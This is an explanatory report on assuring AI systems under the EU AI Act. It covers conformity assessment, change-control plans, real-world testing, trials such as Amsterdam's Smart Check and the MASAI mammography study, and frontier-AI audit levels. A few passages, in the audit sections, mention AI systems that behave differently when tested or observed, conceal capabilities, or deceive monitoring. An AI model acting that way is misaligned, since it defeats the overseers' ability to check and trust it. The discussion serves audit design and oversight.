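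The Act's requirements are broad. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and its training data must be "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into requirements an engineer can check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that recognised European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Most of the work on AI has gone to a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC.

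A standard has its full legal effect only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they produce evidence to the contrary. Providers may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, but for biometric systems they must then go to a notified body.

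The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. EPRS reports that the standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, so it now gives a presumption of conformity.

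Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development. These standards cover much of what a regulator would want to know about a system's behaviour. EN 18286 covers the company's procedures and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), applies to AI providers in every sector, so it cannot specify how many sepsis cases an alert may miss or how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable.

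EN 18286 covers the quality management system, which is a separate duty from the technical requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider that follows it still has no cited standard for those requirements. Unless more standards or common specifications arrive before the rules begin to apply in December 2027, every provider of biometric systems will need a notified body. Recruitment programs will go through internal control whether or not the standards exist, and without them providers will have to decide for themselves what the Act's broad terms mean.

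Even a complete set of standards would leave some hard questions open. A standard can describe several ways to measure bias, but choosing between them involves a judgement about what is fair. Critics say private organisations should not make such choices out of public view. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about how it reviews the AI standards and how transparent and inclusive the drafting process is.

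### Systems that change after assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Using a recruitment program to decide whom to dismiss would probably qualify, even if the code stayed the same, because the provider assessed it for a different purpose.

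Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The definition of substantial modification treats other planned changes, such as scheduled retraining by the provider, the same way.

The United States has a more developed version of this idea. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI devices have three parts:

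1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests a new version must pass and the way it will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, a notified body would normally do this for medical AI, but the provider of a recruitment program would review and approve its own plan.

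If a manufacturer retrains a sepsis alert every three months for each of 50 hospitals, using that hospital's records, it produces 200 new versions a year. Fully assessing each one is unrealistic, and banning retraining could harm patients if the mix of illnesses changes and the old version becomes less accurate. The assessor therefore has to approve a method for producing future versions without seeing any of them.

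The quality of the plan's tests is then crucial. Suppose each new version must detect at least 80 out of 100 recorded sepsis cases. A version whose true detection rate is only 75 percent would still pass by chance about 15 percent of the time. If all 200 versions were that poor, about 30 would reach patients. A stricter pass mark would stop more of them, but it would also reject more good versions. Even at the original mark, a version that truly detects 80 percent of cases would fail 44 percent of the time. A larger sample reduces both errors, but a small hospital may need years to record enough cases.

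It is safer to compare each update with the version the assessor examined than with the previous update. If the plan allows each update to be up to two percentage points worse than the one before, eight updates over two years could make the alert 16 points worse without breaking the rule. It is also safer to test on recent patients whose records the manufacturer has not used for training. The plan should specify when the hospital must return to an earlier version.

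Even when a change falls under the AI Act's exception for approved plans, the EU's medical device rules still require the notified body's approval if the change could affect a certified device's safety or performance. If a hospital itself retrains the alert outside the manufacturer's plan, and this amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider under the Act and needs its own conformity assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, the original manufacturer must help by supplying documentation, information on known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

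A provider knows when it retrains its own system. But if its recruitment program is built on another company's general-purpose model, the program can change when that company updates the model, perhaps without the provider noticing. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A sensible agreement would include notice of updates and the right to keep using the old version until the provider has tested the new one.

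### Should providers assess themselves?

One argument for self-assessment is that a provider already knows its system, has the data and can test a new version the same day. An outside assessor has to learn about the system from documents, and few assessors have experience with AI. The EU initially limited third-party assessment in the AI Act because existing certifiers knew more about product safety than about the risks AI poses in areas such as recruitment and education.

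Certification also adds cost and delay. Certifying a medical device in the EU often takes more than a year, and a small company may run out of money while it waits. If every recruitment program needed a certificate, a shortage of competent notified bodies could keep good products off the market while older, worse ones remained on sale. Self-assessment also leaves legal responsibility with the provider, which risks a fine if it makes a false declaration, because an authority can check the declaration later.

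That last argument depends on a real chance of detection. A company that finds a problem shortly before launch has strong reasons to interpret it generously, and under internal control nobody outside the company will see that decision when it is made. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system. Annex VII adds continuing surveillance by the notified body, which they consider essential for systems that learn or that nobody can fully explain.

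Vague criteria make the conflict of interest worse, because a provider can choose a lenient interpretation without lying. For example, a recruitment company could report only the average scores of men and women, and even an honest assessor might accept this if no standard required the company to test who gets an interview.

The strength of self-assessment therefore depends on how precise the test is and how easily someone else can repeat it. A provider can reasonably check for itself that its system logs each decision, since an inspector can confirm this in minutes. It is much less reasonable for the provider alone to decide whether the remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable. Under the Act, however, the type of product determines who does the assessment, so a recruitment company makes both judgements itself.

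### The PIP breast implants

Third-party assessment has its own conflict of interest, because the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The best-known failure in Europe involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP obtained certification for implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel, then filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

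PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. It reviewed the product's design file and audited PIP's quality system, a procedure similar to the one in Annex VII of the AI Act. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not test implants or examine PIP's business records, although invoices might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

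Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical device law of the time. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, but that once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. It also found that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later. In separate proceedings in 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

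The ruling shows the weakness of a duty that begins only when something looks wrong. PIP's paperwork looked in order because PIP had falsified it, so inspectors had little reason to look further. A provider of emotion-recognition software could do something similar by submitting one model for assessment and selling a cheaper one, with genuine test reports that describe only the model it submitted.

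After the scandal, the EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which requires unannounced audits of most manufacturers that need a notified body, at least once every five years. Inspectors must normally test a sample of products. These audits still apply to AI in medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but it does not expressly require any visit to be unannounced. A biometric system may therefore receive less oversight than a medical one.

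The PIP case shows that an outside assessor must compare the paperwork with the product on sale. As a single case of deliberate fraud, it cannot show how often notified bodies fail. It also does not favour self-assessment, since PIP would have deceived the public even more easily without an inspector. Comparing the paperwork with the product can be quite cheap for software. A notified body can record a digital fingerprint of the certified model, buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat some of its tests. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the fingerprint is harder to verify, and the assessor has to rely more on the repeated tests.

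### How far a certificate supports a claim about use

Conformity assessment is most useful for establishing that the provider tested the same system that it sells. The technical documentation and the notified body's certificate both identify the version. But unless someone later checks the product as customers receive it, the assurance still depends on the provider's honesty, as it did with PIP. Conformity assessment is also difficult to apply to the sepsis alert, because the certificate would cover 50 hospitals that each run a different version.

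The strongest evidence on whether the test cases represent actual use comes from a notified body's access to the test data. The body can compare the patients or faces in the data with the people the provider says the system is for. But the provider writes that description, and deployers may use the system on other people. Under internal control, no independent person makes this comparison before release.

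The choice of measure will remain the weakest part of conformity assessment until the technical standards are ready, and perhaps afterwards. A certificate can show that a sepsis alert met its detection target, but not that meeting the target saves lives.

Neither a document review nor an announced audit can establish whether a system and its provider behave the same when nobody is checking. The AI Act allows notified bodies to carry out surprise visits and tests, but places little obligation on them to do so.

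The Act's rules on substantial modification address later changes to the system itself, and a good change plan can keep a retrained system within tested limits. But if recruiters stop reading the applications that the program ranks low, or doctors begin to ignore the sepsis alert, the software has not changed and the certificate remains valid, even though the effect on applicants and patients may be completely different.

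## Regulatory experiments and trials in real use

Someone has to watch recruiters use a program to find out whether they still read the applications it ranks low, because a conformity certificate doesn't show this. People often confuse such a trial, which tests a system, with a regulatory experiment, which tests a rule.

A labour ministry that wants fairer hiring could run a trial in which it gives a recruitment program to some employers but not others, then compares who gets interviews. In a regulatory experiment, every employer might already use the program, and the ministry would order only some of them to have a person read each rejected application. The program could do well in the trial while the order made no difference, because busy staff approved every rejection without reading the applications. Officials call both kinds of study a "pilot", so it helps to check whether the groups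 differed in their software or in their legal duties.

### Why a comparison group matters

Suppose 20 employers adopt the recruitment program. Women made up 30 percent of the people they interviewed in the six months before adoption and 36 percent in the six months after, and the provider announces that its program has helped women. Suppose we then compare these employers with 20 similar ones that did not adopt it.

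| Employers | Women among interviewees, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the program | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Without the program | 30% | 38% | +8 points |

More women had started applying for these jobs everywhere, so the share would have risen anyway. The estimated effect of the program is the difference between the two changes:

(36 − 30) − (38 − 30) = −2 percentage points.

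The before-and-after figures suggested a benefit, but the program may have held women back slightly.

This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the program. That is doubtful if the employers chose for themselves, since those that adopt new software may also be trying harder to recruit women. Random assignment makes the assumption much more reasonable, because an employer's plans don't affect which group it is placed in. The groups can still differ by chance, and with only 20 employers in each, that difference could easily be larger than two points.

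A before-and-after comparison is especially misleading when an authority picks the worst cases. If it inspects the 50 firms with the most complaints, some of them will have had an unusually bad year, and their complaints will fall the next year even if the inspections have no effect.

### Experiments on rules

An authority usually needs legal permission to treat some people differently from others. An experimentation clause gives that permission by letting the authority set aside a rule, or apply a new one, for a limited time and purpose. Since 2003 the French constitution has allowed laws to contain experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. Germany's Passenger Transport Act lets licensing authorities approve temporary exceptions for trials of new kinds of transport. Such a clause produces no evidence by itself, and an authority that exempts one company learns very little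 if nobody records what happens elsewhere.

The simplest design is a pilot in one region, but the region may be unusual. A stronger design assigns the rule at random. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without conditions, and compared them with others who stayed on ordinary benefits. In the second year, those who received the payment worked about six days more than the comparison group. But at the start of that year the government also tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the payment. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it can't separate the effect of the rule being tested from the effect of another rule change during the trial.

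An authority can also randomise enforcement. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but did not. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injury rates fell 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent.

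Enforcement is probably the easiest area of AI regulation in which to start experimenting. A national authority cannot waive the AI Act's requirements unless the Act allows it, but it has some freedom to decide whom to inspect. If it has staff to inspect 100 of 400 similar employers, it could choose them by lottery and run the same short test on all 400 a year later. It would still investigate serious complaints at once, whether or not the employer had been selected. The 100 inspections would also show how common violations are among employers that nobody had complained about.

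The main legal objection to an experiment is that it imposes different duties on firms in the same position. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related complaint in 2008 from the steelmaker Arcelor, which had to take part in the EU's new carbon market while producers of chemicals and aluminium did not. The court accepted that lawmakers could introduce a new and complex scheme step by step, provided they chose the first industries by objective criteria and reviewed the choice later.

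A lottery arguably treats firms more equally than an official's choice does, since each firm has the same chance of selection and none can lobby for an exemption. This argument is strongest when nobody knows which rule is better. It fails if the authority has good reason to think that one group will suffer serious harm. For example, an authority that believed a sepsis alert was dangerous could not defend letting half of all hospitals use it to measure its effect on patient deaths.

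The other common objection concerns legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them. An authority can largely meet this objection by publishing who is covered, when the experiment ends and what happens to contracts and products afterwards. However, a published end date can distort the result. A firm has little reason to redesign its product for an exemption it knows will last six months, and it has a strong incentive to behave unusually well during the experiment if it hopes to make the exemption permanent.

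AI rules are harder to test this way because one provider may sell the same program to employers in both groups. If the authority requires bias tests for half the employers, the provider may fix the program for all of them. The comparison would then show no effect even though the rule had worked. Assigning the rule to providers avoids this, but there may be too few of them for a useful comparison. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás criticises many experimental rules and sandboxes for weak methods. Weak methods are also a legal problem, since it is hard to justify unequal treatment as an experiment if nobody can learn from the results.

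### Real-world testing under the AI Act

Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act let a provider test a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market, without joining a sandbox. The test can take place before any conformity assessment because the Act does not count it as putting the system on the market.

Originally this covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added products under most of the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, though other laws on testing those products still apply. The wider rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Providers may make little use of them for now, because until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the provider of a recruitment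 program can simply sell it.

The provider starts by writing a plan. The Act defines this plan as a document that describes the test's objectives, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). The Article does not require a comparison group, but an authority could ask about one when it reads the section on methods.

The provider sends the plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* explains that the test counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. This protects companies from slow officials, but a test could also be approved without anyone at an understaffed authority having read the plan.

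The provider must also register the test in an EU database. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the entry names the companies involved, identifies the system and summarises the plan. It must also record whether the test was suspended or terminated, but it need not include the final results, which the provider reports only to the national authority. Under Article 71, the public can see the entry only if the provider agrees. A company could therefore run four trials, advertise the best one and withhold the entries for the others from customers. Authorities could still detect this by checking the database.

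A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why. In a year, a provider can learn whether a recruitment program changes who gets interviews, but not whether the people hired stay in their jobs.

Participants must give informed consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the provider must tell them, including the purpose of the test, its duration and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can have their personal data deleted. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people concerned.

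Consent protects people, but it can make the sample less representative. Suppose a program looks for errors in welfare applications, and 70 of every 1,000 applications contain a serious one. If 90 percent of applicants without serious errors agree to take part but only 40 percent of those with them do, the trial will include 837 sound applications and 28 faulty ones. The error rate in the trial will be 3.2 percent instead of 7 percent, so the trial will understate how many errors there are to find. A provider can at least report how many people refused and, where the law allows it, how they differed from those who agreed.

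It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the program ranked too low, at least until someone else gets the job. A hospital can't undo a late treatment for sepsis, so a trial would probably have to leave doctors free to ignore the software's alerts and keep their usual checks in place. These precautions are necessary, but they make the trial safer than ordinary use will be, so a low rate of harm in the trial may be due more to the checks than to the software.

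The amendment added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI, under a national framework, in cars, aircraft and the other products that the Act leaves mainly to sector laws. Most conditions of Article 60 carry over, including consent and the time limit. The reversibility condition, which would be hard to meet with a moving car, does not. The provider and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval.

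The provider must report any serious incident and must either reduce the danger immediately or suspend or end the test. It must have a procedure for recalling the system quickly, and it remains liable for any damage. The authority can inspect without warning. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 76 Supervision of Testing in Real World Conditions* states that the authority can also order changes to the test or stop it. Within a sandbox, the authority may lift the time limit and the specific condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

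### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested welfare software of this kind in 2023, before Article 60 applied. The city wanted it to pick out applications that deserved a closer look. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

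Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project in unusual detail, because the city gave the investigative newsroom its code and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data. The program, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 pieces of information, which did not include gender or ethnic background, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city had trained it on past investigations, more than half of which caseworkers had labelled as worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the training cases differed greatly from the applications the program would score.

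The city first ran the program on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

Whether a program is biased depends on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original program:

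| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The program treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, improving one of these measures will generally make another worse. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations should fall evenly across groups.

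To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, and less to non-Western applicants in the same position. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The pilot's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register presented the bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach.

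From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted program on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the program in November.

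Some of this is easy to explain. The program had learned from cases in which problems were common, so the threshold score of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The program replaced the caseworkers' selection for every application, so nobody could check whether caseworkers would have made similar mistakes that summer. The city could have created a comparison group by sending half the applications, chosen at random, through the old process.

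Chance may also have played a part. Lighthouse Reports' article does not give the number of applications in the pilot. Suppose the program wrongly flagged 50 of 500 men and 61 of 500 women, a 22 percent difference. A gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. At the same rates, the difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance only with about 1,600 people of each sex.

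The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account, in which the pilot produced positive results on the chosen measures. It attributes the project's end to concerns in the city council, which an advisory body representing benefit recipients shared. Both accounts may be right about why the project ended. On the results, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because its figures come from counts the city produced, although the city could not reproduce all of its earlier analysis. The results would be less open to dispute if the city had published its criteria for success in advance.

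The three-month pilot in one city was a good reason not to use Smart Check. The program had to reduce needless investigations to be worth having, and it failed to do so even under close attention from its own developers. Had it succeeded, the pilot would still have been weak evidence for using the program for years.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest trial so far of an AI system in ordinary work was in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in the public screening programme to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

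*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the trial's first results, covering 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the safe conclusion was that detection had not declined. In the full trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. This was an increase of 29 percent, with 44 percent less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

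Some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with standard reading, in groups of about 53,000 women each, so the trial's most important outcome depended on only 175 cases. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the result narrowly met that standard.

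Gommers and colleagues also reported sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected:

- With AI support: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent.
- With standard reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent.

This difference was statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the extra 76 cancers found at screening. If some of those were harmless, finding them would raise sensitivity without benefiting the women. Interval cancers are a better measure of benefit, and the results for them show that AI support is unlikely to be much worse than standard reading and may well be better. The trial has not shown whether AI support saves lives.

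The design deals with several weaknesses of small trials. The women came from an ordinary public screening programme, so the results do not depend on a few enthusiastic patients. Random assignment removed the problem in the recruitment example, where more women were applying everywhere. The trial also measured radiologists and software working together, as they would in a hospital. It recruited for about 20 months and then followed the women for two years, far longer than Article 60 would allow for a product not yet on the market.

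The results are harder to apply elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one randomised trial has shown increased detection, in one country and with one AI system. The review pooled studies of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist and found an average area under the curve of 0.89, but estimated that the value in a new setting would likely fall between 0.73 and 0.96. A screening programme in another country would therefore need to check the software on its own patients. If only one radiologist reads each mammogram there, the programme would also have to consider that the trial did not compare AI support with a single reader.

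The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers the two were almost the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. Under the trial's procedure, the newer version would therefore send more of the cancers found at screening to two radiologists. This is probably an improvement, but the trial did not test the newer version, so a hospital buying the software now would have to rely on both studies.

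Radiologists' behavior may also change over time. A doctor who has used the software for five years and rarely seen it miss anything may look less carefully at an image with a score of 2. The trial ended too early to detect this. A hospital could check for it by sending a small random sample of low-scoring images to a second radiologist each month.

### AI Live Testing in the United Kingdom

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, runs AI Live Testing, a scheme that falls between a trial and a sandbox. Firms try AI systems in real markets with advice from the FCA and its technical partner, the London company Advai. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) set out plans for two groups of roughly five to ten firms each.

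The first group of seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, began in October 2025. They tested AI for uses including debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. A second group of eight began in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA (2026) lists Barclays, Experian and UBS among them, with uses such as detecting money laundering, explaining credit scores to customers and letting AI agents make payments. The pension and insurance company Scottish Widows is in both groups, so the scheme covers 14 firms. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

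The FCA's AI Live Testing is in several ways a sandbox, since it is voluntary and temporary, and the regulator selects and advises the firms. But it is meant for systems that are nearly ready for the market, and in describing it the FCA stresses performance in live markets, "in practice and not just in theory". The FCA has a separate Supercharged Sandbox for firms that are still experimenting.

Whether the scheme also counts as a trial depends on what the firms measure. A bank runs a trial if it gives an AI adviser to a random half of the customers who ask for help with debt, then compares how many in each group are still in arrears a year later. The result is evidence of the adviser's effect. A bank that only discusses its risk controls with the FCA and watches for complaints gets useful supervision but learns little about what the adviser does for customers. The same scheme can include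 both, and its evaluation will be much more informative if it treats them separately.

The evaluation's findings will be hard to generalize to the rest of the industry, because the 14 firms applied to take part, the FCA chose them, and specialists helped them test. Even if the FCA had picked the firms at random and none had a serious problem, the true share of firms with such a problem could be as high as 19 percent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Since the 14 volunteered, the share among other firms could be higher still.

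The scheme is better suited to teaching the regulator. Many respondents to the FCA's proposal did not know how to decide when a system was ready. Some asked whether it had to match or clearly outperform the people who now do the job, and some warned that models can behave quite differently in live use than in validation. Working through such questions with 14 firms can help the regulator write better guidance for thousands. *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October, already draws partly on AI Live Testing.

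Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep the scheme separate from its ordinary supervision. Separation should make firms more open about failures, but the more complete it is, the less supervisors can use what the testers find. The FCA could tell firms in advance which problems will stay within the scheme and which it will always pass on to supervisors, such as continuing harm to customers.

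## Technical audits: access, methods and manipulation

The firms in AI Live Testing volunteered for it, but a technical audit can cover a system whose provider does not want to be audited, and it can take place years after release. The auditor checks the system against stated criteria and reports a finding, for example that a recruitment program shortlists women for full-time jobs at three-quarters of the rate for men.

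*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes the auditor's job as judging whether the evidence supports a particular claim about a defined system. This evidence can include test results, logs, data and development records. A benchmark gives a score but does not establish which claim the score supports or how high it has to be. An audit of a management system, such as one against EN 18286, covers a company's procedures and need not test the AI system itself.

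A technical audit can be much narrower than a conformity assessment, and its criteria need not come from the law. The two overlap in practice, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) classifies assessments by notified bodies as external audits.

### Who commissions the audit

A provider can ask its own staff to audit a system. Staff know the system well and can fix problems before release, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely find such audits credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. A provider or deployer can also hire an outside firm. This adds some independence, but the auditor may hope for another contract. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Auditors who specialize in the most advanced AI would struggle to stay below that share because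 they have so few possible clients.

Regulators can commission audits, and researchers and journalists can audit systems without anyone's permission. Uninvited auditors choose their own questions but usually see only what the public sees. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete view. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often notice behaviour in real use that controlled tests did not produce.

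### What each kind of access reveals

The table shows what an auditor of a recruitment program could learn from each kind of access.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the score changes when only the applicant's name changes | How real applicants fare, and whether customers get the same answers as the auditor |
| Internal data and logs | Whom employers rejected, and how often recruiters overruled the program | Why the model gave those scores, and anything nobody recorded |
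| Model internals | Which features of a CV affect the score, and possibly whether the model reacts to signs of a test | What employers do with the scores |
| Documents and staff | What the provider knew, and which tests it ran but did not publish | Whether the documents describe the product on sale |

Auditors usually call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to the model's internals "white-box". The meaning of "grey-box" varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, instructions and settings of a deployed system but not the model itself, which is the access a company usually has when it builds on someone else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.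 An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had access to.

More access does not always give an auditor better evidence, because the access needed depends on the question. An auditor cannot tell whether a hiring model discriminates just by reading its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A year of hiring records would usually be more useful. An auditor testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon might instead need a version with its safeguards switched off, to see what could happen if they failed.

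### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. The levels are for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
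|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
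| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and hardware inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

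The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself, so a clean result means only that a few weeks of testing revealed nothing serious. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest.

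Higher levels also cover whole companies rather than single systems, because an accurate audit of one system can mislead readers about anything else. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal version with far more permissions. A chatbot that passed an audit in March may also have a weaker filter in April. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

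The proposal gives auditors useful terms, but its cost figures are very uncertain, and its lists of what each level detects are based on judgement and precedents from other industries. A good test would be to plant known faults in a company's systems and count how many an AAL-2 team finds.

### Four methods

In a paired-input test, the auditor submits pairs of cases that differ in only one trait. Suppose the auditor sends a recruitment program 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 940 pairs both get the same result, in 40 only the man gets an interview, and in 20 only the woman does. If the name made no difference, the 60 pairs with different results should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the name affects the result. But real men and women differ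 in more than their names, so a program that penalised career breaks could pass this test and still reject many mothers.

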